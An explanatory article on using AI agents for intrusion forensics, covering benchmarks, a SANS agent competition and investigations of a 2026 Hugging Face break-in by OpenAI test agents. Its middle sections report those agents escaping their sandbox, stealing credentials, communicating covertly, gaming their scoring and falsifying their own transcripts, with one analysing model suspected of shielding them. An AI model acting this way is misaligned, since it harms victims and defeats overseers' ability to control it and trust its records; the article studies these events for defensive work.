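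Fumero and colleagues compared three agent designs and six models on 20 attacks, then tested the best combination on ten new attacks that used vulnerabilities from 2025. It solved eight, but with only ten cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. A simple sequence of specialised components worked better than a single agent, which tended to lose focus, and better than nested teams, which failed to coordinate. On an extended version of CFA-Bench, a similar test from 2025, their agent identified the right vulnerability in 68% of cases, compared with 14% for the best agent from the original study.

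A panel of 25 experts also judged CyberSleuth's reports complete, useful and coherent. The ratings are good evidence that people can use the reports, but only the comparison with the known attacks measures their accuracy. The task is easier than most real investigations because the traffic is unencrypted and contains nothing unrelated to the attack.

In *DiagChain*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer intrusions and recorded where each reconstruction first went wrong. They made three versions of each of 23 sets of attack logs from Linux, Windows and cloud systems, one with only the core evidence and two with increasing amounts of other activity. The agent had to list the intruder's actions in order and cite records for each. The answer key contains 849 steps.

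The strongest configuration completed only 39.6% of the steps without a failure. The smaller models, Qwen-3-32b and Llama 4 Scout, often retrieved the right records but left them out of the answer. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 more often failed at putting the evidence in order. Adding unrelated activity mainly caused agents to miss records altogether.

GPT-5.5 encountered 84.5% of the relevant evidence on average but cited only 61.9% in its steps. The final report doesn't show what was left out, but a responder can compare it with the agent's log to find the missing records and examine why the agent dropped them.

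When Liu and colleagues let GLM-5.2 take more than 15 turns, it found more evidence but made no fewer errors in using it, and its ordering of steps became less stable. They got much larger gains from a full system that kept a working draft of the intrusion, linked each step to records and rejected steps without support. On 12 cases, this system put 94% of step pairs in the right order, compared with 78% for GLM-5.2 without the search tool, and failed to use 5% of the evidence it retrieved, compared with 40%. The full system was slightly worse at grouping records into steps, and Liu and colleagues did not test which of its parts produced the gains.

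The search method is also worth copying. The software finds the first records by keyword, then adds others that mention the same account, process, file or computer, as well as the entries just before and after. In the invented log, a search for the file server login would also bring up the address server's entries because they contain the same address, though the agent would still have to convert the times.

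The answer key mostly records the order of events, and Liu and colleagues caution that it does not prove what caused them. A perfect score would therefore show that an agent can put the intruder's actions in the right order, but not that it can explain why one led to another.

*Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* tests an agent on real evidence from 100 compromised systems. The agent works inside Timesketch, a widely used open-source timeline tool, and found individual attack records with high precision and recall. This helps a responder facing millions of log lines, but most of the failures that Liu and colleagues recorded in the stronger models came after the stage of finding records.

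None of these tests covers the leading models of December 2026. The newest models in SIABench are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.5 is among the newest in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Current models would probably score higher, but so far better models have still tended to fail, only later in the process.

### The "Find Evil!" agents

The largest practical trial so far was "Find Evil!", a competition that the SANS Institute ran from April to June 2026. Entrants built forensic agents for the SIFT Workstation, SANS's free collection of forensic tools. Each agent had to correct its own errors without help and trace every finding to a specific piece of evidence. SANS (2026) reports that 123 of 291 submissions reached judging, and that 90 practising responders carried out 1,775 evaluations. The judges ran the agents on case data, tried to make them alter the evidence, and reran the finalists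 on evidence the teams had not seen.

The winners divide the work in a similar way. A language model forms hypotheses, chooses what to examine and writes the account, while ordinary software controls what the model can do. The software offers typed tools, which accept only specified kinds of input. A tool that lists processes might accept only the name of a memory image, so the model cannot use it to delete a file. The model has no general command line, the evidence is read-only, and a log records every tool call. The software also checks that the evidence cited in each finding exists, and rejects the finding if it does not.

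Mulder, the first-place agent, has 145 such tools and challenges its own conclusions before it writes the report. TRUDI, which came second, applies more than 15 checks on the server that runs the tools, where the model cannot change them. When it received a briefing with planted indicators, TRUDI searched for them, found nothing and rejected the briefing. Camel, in third place, lets the model write short programs in a restricted environment instead of calling tools one at a time, and links each finding to the exact script and command that produced it. FindEvil, in fourth, specialises in Linux. Protocol SIFT++, in fifth, has a second agent, the Skeptic, which reruns tools to try to refute the first agent's findings. In one rerun it withdrew a rootkit finding it had confirmed.

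These examples of self-correction are encouraging, but they are selected successes. The figures that SANS published also measure quite different things.

| Agent | Published result | Source of the result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulder | Found 119 of 143 traces of compromise | A judge's own test | Recall of 83% on one disk image, with no count of false findings |
| Mulder | 773 tool calls on 11 systems and 120 gigabytes | One recorded run | Amount of work, not accuracy |
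| FindEvil | 98.6% recall on 552 attacks | The entry's test suite | Detection of attacks chosen for that suite |
| Protocol SIFT++ | Perfect precision and recall | A judge's comment on one public case | Agreement with a published answer key |
| Protocol SIFT++ | Refused 14 of 14 destructive attempts | Tests of its safeguards | Protection of evidence, not accuracy |

The judge's test of Mulder is the best evidence of accuracy because the judge chose the disk image. The 24 traces Mulder missed could include another way for the intruder to return, so a person has to continue the investigation. Protocol SIFT++'s perfect score is less informative because its model may have been trained on the public case or discussions of it.

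The judges' praise is evidence that experienced responders found the agents practical, but it can't replace a common test that counts correct, false and missed findings. SANS gives no such counts for the finalists' reruns. Claims about speed are also imprecise. An earlier prototype examined a compromised computer on stage in about 14 minutes, but SANS says in one account that the same work takes a day by hand and in another that it takes a week or longer.

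The competition software can reject a finding that cites a non-existent log entry, but this check would not catch the false payroll story, which cites only real entries. SANS's conclusion that the competition's safeguards effectively ruled out fabrication is therefore too strong if fabrication includes false conclusions. SANS is more cautious in its guidance. It expects a trained responder to validate the findings of Protocol SIFT, the system that entrants had to extend, and requires formal validation and outside scrutiny before anyone uses such a tool for court evidence.

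### Making a finding checkable

A citation is useful only if the reader can follow it to a record and see that the record supports the claim. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models meet this requirement, using saved logs from an agent in a simulated bank. In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and noted that it had relied on "in-3". The log shows the same number in the bill and the transfer, but an investigator also needs the table that links "in-3" to the bill, because without it "in-3" could refer to something else.

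Yun and colleagues removed this table and asked two models which record each note referred to. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could establish the answer without the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a record anyway in 26 of the 28 and was right in 22. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 21 and was right in 12. A test that counted only correct answers would have rewarded these guesses, even though an investigator with the same evidence could not tell which were right.

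With the table restored, Claude gave 24 supported answers and GPT-5.6 Luna gave 21. Both still made mistakes, so keeping the right records is necessary but does not ensure that a model reads them correctly. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors in the 64 cases, with or without the table, because it gave no answer when a link was missing. Software of this kind should check every claim that a value appears in a particular record.

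Asking a second model is a weaker check. Without the table, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. But Anand and colleagues found that models rarely raised the same false alarms, and suggest combining several models to reduce them. A second model can help sort a queue of alerts, but its agreement does not make up for missing evidence.

For each finding, the agent should save the claim, the location of the original record, the exact command that extracted it and the command's output. Another responder can then repeat the command on the same read-only image. Yun and colleagues also recommend recording which version of the evidence supported the finding, and whether a search found nothing or could not be completed. In a summary, "no logins from the warehouse laptop" can be easily confused with "no log from the warehouse laptop", but only the first is evidence that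 the laptop was not involved.

Software can also check some links between records automatically. A program cannot act before it starts, and unless someone has interfered with the network, a computer cannot log in from an address assigned to another machine at that moment. *HunterAgent* (2026) warns that unconstrained agents write "fluent but causally impossible paths", and its design limits the model to proposing hypotheses that other software must verify. A rule comparing each login with the address server's records would have exposed the false payroll story, if the software had first converted the timestamps to a common clock.

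A language model can write a clear, confident narrative from complete evidence, partial evidence or a wrong link, so fluent writing doesn't show that the account is correct. The narrative may be smoother because the agent dropped records that did not fit. Intruders can also plant text in logs to change the agent's conclusions, as Nakajima showed. A responder with little time should start with the few links that the rest of the account depends on and open the original records behind them. In the accounts-office case, that means checking who had 10.0.0.23 at 03:02 before reading the agent's explanation of the theft.

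## Two investigations of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Unlike benchmarks, real intrusions have no answer key. The break-in at Hugging Face is unusually well documented, and two teams used agents to reconstruct it from different records.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. One was an unreleased research model and the other was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran as agents on test machines that were supposed to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's August report, agents got onto the internet on 8 July, found Hugging Face users' credentials there, and broke into parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had not intended this; the agents were trying to do well on the test. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed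 the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were its own and announced this the next day.

### Rebuilding the intrusion from the intruder's log

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system in which a language model sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. This is evidence that such triage can catch a real intrusion, but the disclosure does not show how quickly or reliably it does so, because it omits the time of the first signal and the number of false alarms the system raises. The agents were inside for about two and a half days, including a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that part of the delay was in getting a person to look.

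Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion using some of the agents' own logs, evidence that few victims get. It recovered them while stopping the intrusion, from a machine outside its network that the agents had taken over and used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of how it matched these logs with records from its own servers. The reconstruction contains about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Hugging Face grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

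Analysis agents used the log to build a timeline, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The intruder had split up and encrypted many of its payloads. Hugging Face decoded most of them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the company ran on its own machines after hosted models blocked its requests.

Separating damage from noise was probably the most valuable of these jobs, because most of the actions failed. According to Adrien Carreira, one of Hugging Face's investigators, whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used an option that only simulates the result (Fortune, 2026). A log entry that appears to show a server being deleted could therefore record only a simulation.

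An intruder's log shows what the intruder tried, but investigators need the victim's records to see what happened on the victim's systems. An analysis agent that read only the intruder's log might report thousands of failed attempts as damage. The intruding agents also controlled the machine that held their log and could have altered it. Comparing the log with Hugging Face's records can reveal some tampering, but not in entries about actions that never reached Hugging Face's systems.

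Calling an action a decoy implies that the intruder wanted to mislead the defenders, which the log alone cannot establish. Responders can determine from the log that an action had no effect, but it may simply have failed. The researchers who later read the agents' reasoning found only rare and weak signs of a wish to hide from people.

OpenAI's findings later provided an outside check on some of Hugging Face's results. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own evidence. Because the two companies had started from different records, this is good evidence that Hugging Face had correctly identified those two credentials as stolen. It does not show how many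 other stolen credentials the analysis missed.

At least one detail in the published account, the duration, was wrong. Hugging Face later corrected its wording, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. The error can matter because responders use the duration to decide which logs to search and which passwords to replace.

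### Hours instead of days

Hugging Face says its agents did in hours what would usually take days. The disclosure does not state how many hours or people the work took, and nobody analysed the same log without a model, so the comparison relies on the company's own estimate of how long the work would have taken without the agents.

The estimate is plausible. A person who spent one minute on each of the 6,280 clusters would need about 105 hours, and many clusters would take longer because of the encryption. Several copies of a model can read different parts of the log at once. But analysts without a language model could have used ordinary scripts to group repeated commands and match times, which might have removed much of the work.

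The hours also cannot cover the whole investigation. The full technical account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came out on 27 July, two weeks after the company shut the agents out. Some of that time presumably went to writing, legal review and exchanges with OpenAI. A responder who expects similar help from an agent should plan for a quick first account and a much slower final one.

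Hugging Face also says the analysis let it match the adversary's speed, but the dates don't support this. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrative control across several groups of machines. They still had access a day later. Much of their activity had stopped by then, but only because a large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Some process outside Hugging Face probably ended them. Fast analysis helped the company understand the intrusion but did not stop its fastest phase.

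In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins (2026), the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, disputes the idea that AI has made attacks so fast that only AI can stop them. Attackers have automated their work for decades. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison, and Hutchins argues that familiar defences without AI stop even the fastest attacks.

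The Hugging Face figures support Hutchins on speed. The agents took 22 seconds on average for each recorded action, and in that time Slammer's early infections would have grown about sixfold. Most of Hugging Face's repairs also fit the argument, because they don't require a language model. The company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced credentials, tightened the rules on what may run on its servers and made alerts reach people sooner.

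Elastic, which sells security software, similarly reports that its existing detection rules watch for the kinds of behaviour seen in the intrusion. This is weaker evidence, because Elastic matched its rules to the attack after Hugging Face published the details.

Speed is only part of the problem in reconstructing an intrusion. A worm repeats the same steps on each victim, so an analyst who understands one copy largely understands them all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose their steps as they went and replaced failed approaches with new ones. In its comments to Fortune, Hugging Face points to the resulting volume of evidence that defenders have to interpret. Hutchins's argument is a good reason to spend money on prevention before buying an AI system that promises to respond at "machine speed", but a much weaker reason to read 17,600 varied actions by hand.

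### Investigating the agents themselves

OpenAI had records that Hugging Face lacked, including transcripts of the agents' runs with their commands, the output they received and their reasoning as written at the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, sent three researchers to study these records. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did, why they did it, how they cooperated and whether they concealed their actions.

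The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The messages were hard to count because the agents had cut most files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The copy of the board contained 1.2 million entries, of which more than a million were fragments of about 5,900 files.

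Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if the average were only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often directed large groups of other agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of API credits, the prepaid allowance for using a hosted model. OpenAI had to remove filters that at first blocked some of the work.

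To study the agents' behaviour, the investigators ran 12 sweeps of the transcripts. In each, GPT-5.6 Sol read every section of every transcript, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from one to five. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, searched some of the transcripts further and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read a small part of the original material, mostly passages chosen by the agents doing the analysis.

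This arrangement makes an agent's omissions much harder to find than its misdescriptions. A person can open the transcript and see that the agent has misdescribed a passage it quotes, but has no reason to open the transcript if the agent overlooks the passage. The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to understand and did not always put the important findings first. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could but acknowledge that they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

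### Measuring what was missing

The investigators' best safeguard was a test of whether they had the right transcripts. On their second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and had an agent search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the author for only three of those.

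OpenAI repeated the search more thoroughly and identified an author for six of the 15 messages, so the analysis agent had missed at least half of the authors it could have found. OpenAI still could not identify an author for the other nine messages, so most of the relevant activity was evidently missing from the collection. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the collection contained roughly 30% of that activity.

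OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, a search for the message board's address. Some were already in the first collection. In a new sample of 100 messages, the agent found the exact action that had produced 93, identified the likely author of six more, and could not explain one. With one failure in 100, agents outside the collection could still have written about 5% of the messages. Many transcripts also had gaps or ended early, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

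The larger collection changed the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators did not know that some agents had falsified their own records, and they could not follow the agents' large joint projects from start to finish. The first 285 transcripts would have been enough for a detailed report that seemed complete but missed both the falsification and the full course of those projects.

A responder can use the same test on a much smaller case, such as the accounts-office investigation. The responder could pick 100 connections to the intruder's address at random from the firewall log and check whether the agent's timeline accounts for each one. If it accounts for all 100, it probably omits less than about 3% of such connections. A person or a script should check them, because the agent that overlooked a record may overlook it again. The test can't reveal an address that nobody has linked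 to the intruder.

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run began and ended, but not when the agent took each action. The investigators looked for places where an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the computer's date, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from the others. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes.

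Those errors are small enough for investigators to follow events hour by hour, but not second by second. The test also favours easy cases, because known times tend to cluster. The worst prediction was about nine hours off. One agent appeared to have tampered with its record before the message board existed, and the investigators concluded that a wrong date or a misordered transcript was the more likely explanation.

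### Errors by the analysis agents

Wijk and colleagues report several errors by the AI agents they used for analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two collections of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look through the transcripts for anything interesting, it found some useful examples, but many of its claims did not hold up.

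The most instructive error was an analysis agent's misjudgement of a malicious change that an attacking agent had proposed to Hugging Face's private code. The attacking agent had used stolen credentials and given the change a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading in this way. When they had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first write-up might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

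Checking the citations would not have caught this, because the event and the approvals the agents discussed were real. Their mistake was to give weight to permission from other participants in the break-in. The review added nothing because the second agent shared the first one's weakness. A forensic agent might similarly describe an intruder's scripts as maintenance because the intruder had labelled them that way in reassuring comments.

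The sweeps produced false alarms and also missed cases. One sweep for agents that had considered warning a person about the hacking returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. False alarms are a minor problem for such a rare behaviour, because a person can read ten passages in an afternoon. Missed cases are a bigger concern. A sweep for deception missed the falsified records, which the investigators found only through later follow-up work.

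The wording of a question could also change a result greatly. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some tampering with the test's scoring. Both figures may be right, but a percentage from a model-run sweep means little without the definition the model applied.

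Better instructions reduced some of these problems. Wijk and colleagues still think a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports. The choice was therefore between an error-prone investigation of nearly all the evidence and a more careful one of a tiny part of it. The more careful investigation would also have had risks, since even 285 transcripts had turned out to omit most of the attack.

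### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, contained falsified tool calls. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. Some of them therefore broke into the system that ran their commands and changed what it did. The transcript would then show a different command from the one the machine ran, or output that the command had never produced.

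In one test, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the result. Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment like this one. They found none used to hide part of the attack, but they cannot rule this out, because a successful falsification might leave nothing to find. The count of 96 is probably too low, because the sweep that produced it missed several known examples, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

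The experiments were easy to recognise partly because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing and celebrated when it worked. Each falsification also required preparatory commands, which remained visible in the transcript. An investigator who suspects such tampering can therefore look for these commands and should doubt everything after them. A more careful agent might not write down its plans, and responders rarely have access to an intruder's reasoning anyway.

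A log outside an agent's reach prevents the agent from editing old entries. The agents at OpenAI also tried to edit old entries, but the files they could reach were not the transcripts that the investigators later read. An external log does not ensure that a new entry is true if the agent controls the component that reports it.

Investigators can check an agent's transcript against records from the systems it interacted with. If a transcript shows that an agent downloaded a file, the server that supplied the file should have a record of the download. Hugging Face had such records for its own systems. Wijk and colleagues could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its infrastructure themselves, so they relied more heavily on the transcripts.

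The investigators also could not rule out major changes to the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, though they consider such changes unlikely. On 19 July, agents had gained administrative control of the system that ran the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and never saw an attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

### Using a suspect as the analyst

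GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It ran about 5% of the agents involved, and the research model ran nearly all the others. Wijk and colleagues point out that it had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and they worried that reading the transcripts might make it more inclined to protect those agents. They did not notice it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have.

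GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about, which would make their behaviour look better than it was, whether or not the model intended to mislead. Using the reports alone, the investigators could not tell bias from deception, but either can distort the findings in the same way. The greatest risk is to reassuring conclusions, such as the finding that the agents rarely tried to hide from people.

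Repeating part of the analysis with an unrelated model would have been a useful check. The investigators could then have read the transcripts on which the models disagreed. This would not have been simple to arrange, because OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

Hugging Face used an unrelated model, but this was partly luck. When it chose GLM-5.2, it did not yet know which model had been used in the attack, and its disclosure mentions an open-weight model as one possibility. Responders who suspect that an AI agent was behind an intrusion will often be in the same position. If they have two models from different developers ready, they can replace one that turns out to be involved.

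### Comparing the investigations

| | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The intruder's log, matched with the company's own records | Transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and a copy of their message board |
| Model used | GLM-5.2, on Hugging Face's machines | GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied by OpenAI |
| Strongest check | Stolen credentials that OpenAI also found | Search for the authors of 100 random messages |
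| Model errors described | None in the July disclosure | Missing data, invented differences, misleading accounts of behaviour |
| Independence | Victim investigating its own systems, with outside specialists | Outside researchers, with scope and data set by OpenAI |

Each team's evidence limited the questions it could answer. Hugging Face could use its log to establish which commands had run and what they had affected, but the log provided little evidence of motive. The company inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the solutions to the test. An analysis agent working for Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It judged that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

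Hugging Face was therefore partly right, and it had presented its view as an inference. Its summary also describes the intruder as a single agent, although hundreds took part. The figures on motive rely on the agent's classifications, which the investigators did not have time to check carefully. Still, the transcripts, unlike a list of commands, contain direct statements of what the agents wanted.

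The two accounts agree on the main dates, including the first access to Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and the end of access on 13 July. This agreement is some evidence that the dates are correct, because OpenAI's transcripts and Hugging Face's logs are separate records. For the technical details of the break-in, however, Wijk and colleagues relied partly on what Hugging Face and OpenAI had already published, so agreement on those details does not confirm them.

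Wijk and colleagues looked for their agents' errors and published them, while Hugging Face's disclosure does not describe how anyone checked the analysis, so the table does not show that GLM-5.2 made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's agents probably also had an easier task. A wrongly decoded payload usually looks like gibberish, and another record can confirm that someone used a stolen credential, whereas a misleading description of an agent's motives can sound plausible.

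Neither team was fully independent. As the victim, Hugging Face had an interest in showing that the damage was limited and the response quick. Its disclosure also recommends having an open-weight model ready, and Hugging Face hosts such models. OpenAI's report provides some check on the reported damage, since it describes access to 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and the theft of four private code repositories. OpenAI is also a party to the incident, but it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help validate its key findings.

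Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI apart from free API credits. OpenAI defined the period they could examine, excluded its own response from the scope and could remove any non-public information from the report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cuts marked in the text. They also admit considering that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and say that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their report is a good source on how the agents behaved, but it was not meant to judge whether OpenAI should have caught them sooner.

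The Hugging Face case supports using agents for decoding, listing and matching when records from more than one place are available. The METR and Redwood case supports using agents to search a collection that nobody could read, if someone measures what the search misses. The METR and Redwood case gives much less support for accepting an agent's account of what an intruder intended. In the accounts-office case, an agent could list every login from the warehouse laptop, and a script could compare the list with the file server's log. If the company suspects that an employee helped the intruder, a person should read the original records before anyone accuses the employee.

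## Removing the intruder and restoring systems

Working out what happened in an intrusion doesn't remove the intruder's access. In the accounts-office case, the responder has identified two infected computers, a suspicious warehouse laptop, the accountant's stolen password and a command-and-control address. The company now has to remove all of the intruder's access, in an order that preserves evidence and keeps the intruder from getting back in partway through.

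### The order of the work

In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu divide a response into containment, assessment, preservation of evidence, eviction, hardening and restoration. Their example is a server infected with ransomware. The responder unplugs the server, blocks the ransomware's command-and-control address and looks for other machines that contact it. The responder then copies the server's disk before wiping it, upgrades the obsolete operating system and restores the data from a trusted backup.

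Responders have to copy the disk before wiping it because it may hold the only record of what the intruder stole. They also have to close the entry point before reconnecting the computer, because the same attack can succeed again if a clean computer still has the same flaw. Hammar and colleagues put hardening after eviction, which is safe as long as the computer stays off the network until both are finished.

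If the accountant chooses a new password on the infected computer, the intruder may record that one too, so the company should first isolate the computer and then change the password from a clean machine. A new password also may not end existing sessions, because many services give a logged-in program a token, a temporary pass that works until it expires or someone revokes it. If the intruder has stolen the key that a service uses to sign its tokens, revoking individual tokens achieves little, since the intruder can make new ones.

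The responder then removes the intruder's programs, the settings that restart them, and any accounts the intruder added, or rebuilds the machines entirely. The responder should do this on all affected machines before reconnecting any, since one surviving copy can reinfect the rest.

The last step is to verify the cleanup. The responder can try the old passwords to confirm they no longer work, test that the original flaw is closed, search every computer for the known indicators and check that ordinary services still run. An absence of alerts is evidence of a successful cleanup only if the sensors are working, so it helps to trigger a harmless test alert on each rebuilt machine.

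Different teams can do some of this work at the same time. Hammar and colleagues describe the response to the WannaCry worm in Britain's health service in 2017. Containment took about eight hours, patching about five days and full restoration about a week. Because the work overlapped, recovery took about one week instead of two.

### How one missed password undoes the cleanup

Suppose the warehouse laptop also held the password for a service account, which is an account used by a program rather than a person. The nightly backup program uses this one to log in to every computer in the company. The intruder copied the password, but no surviving log shows it. The company finishes its cleanup on Sunday without changing the password, and on Monday the intruder uses it to log back in.

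| Cleanup step | Result on Sunday | Result after Monday's login |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild both accounts computers and the laptop | All three are clean | The intruder installs new malware on all three |
| Replace the accountant's password | The stolen password is useless | The new malware records the replacement |
| Block the command-and-control address | The old channel is closed | The new malware uses another address |
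| Fix the weakness that let the attachment run | The original way in is closed | The intruder does not need it |
| Check the latest backup | The backup is clean | The backup account can alter or delete it |

The company carried out every step correctly but still has to repeat nearly all of them. The investigation will also be harder this time, because the intruder now knows someone is looking and the new malware won't match the old detection rules.

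The risk of missing one of the intruder's ways back in rises quickly with their number. If there are *k*, and the responder has an independent chance *q* of finding each, the chance of finding them all is *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. If *q* is 90% and *k* is ten, this chance is only about 35%. In practice the chances of finding each are not independent, but the calculation shows why responders often replace every credential that an affected computer could have exposed, instead of only those the intruder used according to the logs.

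### Cleaning a computer or rebuilding it

A responder can clean a compromised computer by removing the intruder's changes and keeping everything else, or rebuild it by erasing the disk and reinstalling the system from a known-good image, a saved copy that the organisation has reason to trust. Cleaning is usually faster and preserves undocumented settings, but it works only if the responder has found every change. Rebuilding also removes changes on the disk that the responder missed.

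Rebuilding a system does not revoke a stolen password or remove malware from firmware, and an old image may contain the flaw that let the intruder in. Restoring data can also bring back a backdoor that the intruder hid in a database, for example as a stored procedure.

The choice depends partly on cost. Let cleaning take *c* hours of work and rebuilding *r* hours, let a return by the intruder cost *L* hours, and let the chance of a return be *p*<sub>c</sub> after cleaning and *p*<sub>r</sub> after rebuilding. Rebuilding costs less on average when

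(*p*<sub>c</sub> − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*L* > *r* − *c*.

If cleaning the accounts computer takes three hours, rebuilding it takes eight and the intruder's return would lose the company 200 hours, rebuilding is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a return by more than 2.5 percentage points. It almost certainly does, because a responder can easily overlook a setting that restarts the intruder's program. For a factory server that nobody remembers how to install, rebuilding might take several weeks. The company might reasonably clean that server instead, restrict its network connections and watch it closely.

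### What Hugging Face rebuilt

Hugging Face followed much the same sequence after the July 2026 intrusion. It closed the entry flaws, replaced the affected credentials, removed the agents' foothold and rebuilt the compromised machines. By 16 July it had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution, and it advised its users to replace their own access tokens. The company checked its published software packages and its container images, the templates it uses to start programs on its servers, and found no tampering. This check matters for the rebuild as well as for customers, because a tampered template would have put the intruder's code onto the new machines.

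Deleting the programs the intruder was visibly running would not have removed it. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a commentary on the company's technical account, the agents had software that restarted itself after deletion on eleven machines. They had also read a stored object containing 136 keys, and one of the credentials they took worked on several clusters, the groups of machines that run the company's services. Replacing that credential on only one cluster would have repeated the mistake with the backup account.

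Hugging Face eventually rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across its systems, and responders could not reliably tell this code from real rootkits. They rebuilt any system they had doubts about, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register. The article also says tearing down whole clusters was often the safest way to contain the attack.

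None of these accounts gives the number of rebuilt machines that contained a rootkit, so we can't tell how much of the rebuilding was necessary. Rebuilding may still have been the right decision, because rootkits hide themselves and checking each machine could have taken longer than replacing it.

Hugging Face could take this approach because it could quickly make new servers from templates. *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists measures that worked, including large-scale credential replacement and "immutable infrastructure", in which operators replace servers instead of modifying them. A company that has configured its only file server by hand for ten years cannot quickly replace it during an incident. The alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* advises security chiefs to test rapid recovery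 from known-good images within a month, which would at least show whether they have working images.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, argues in a piece for SANS that rebuilding from known-good images is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. That is good advice for a suspicious server, but a company still has to investigate, because otherwise the same intruder could compromise the rebuilt systems. Hugging Face had to know how the agents got in so it could close the flaws, and which credentials they had touched so it could decide what to replace first.

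### Testing agents on cleanup plans

Few researchers have tested whether agents can plan such a cleanup. *SecRespond*, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, is the most thorough attempt. The researchers set up ten cloud servers (eight Linux, two Windows), attacked each one over a network and saved its disk. They modelled the attacks on patterns from 372 real compromised servers, but the test includes no customer's machine.

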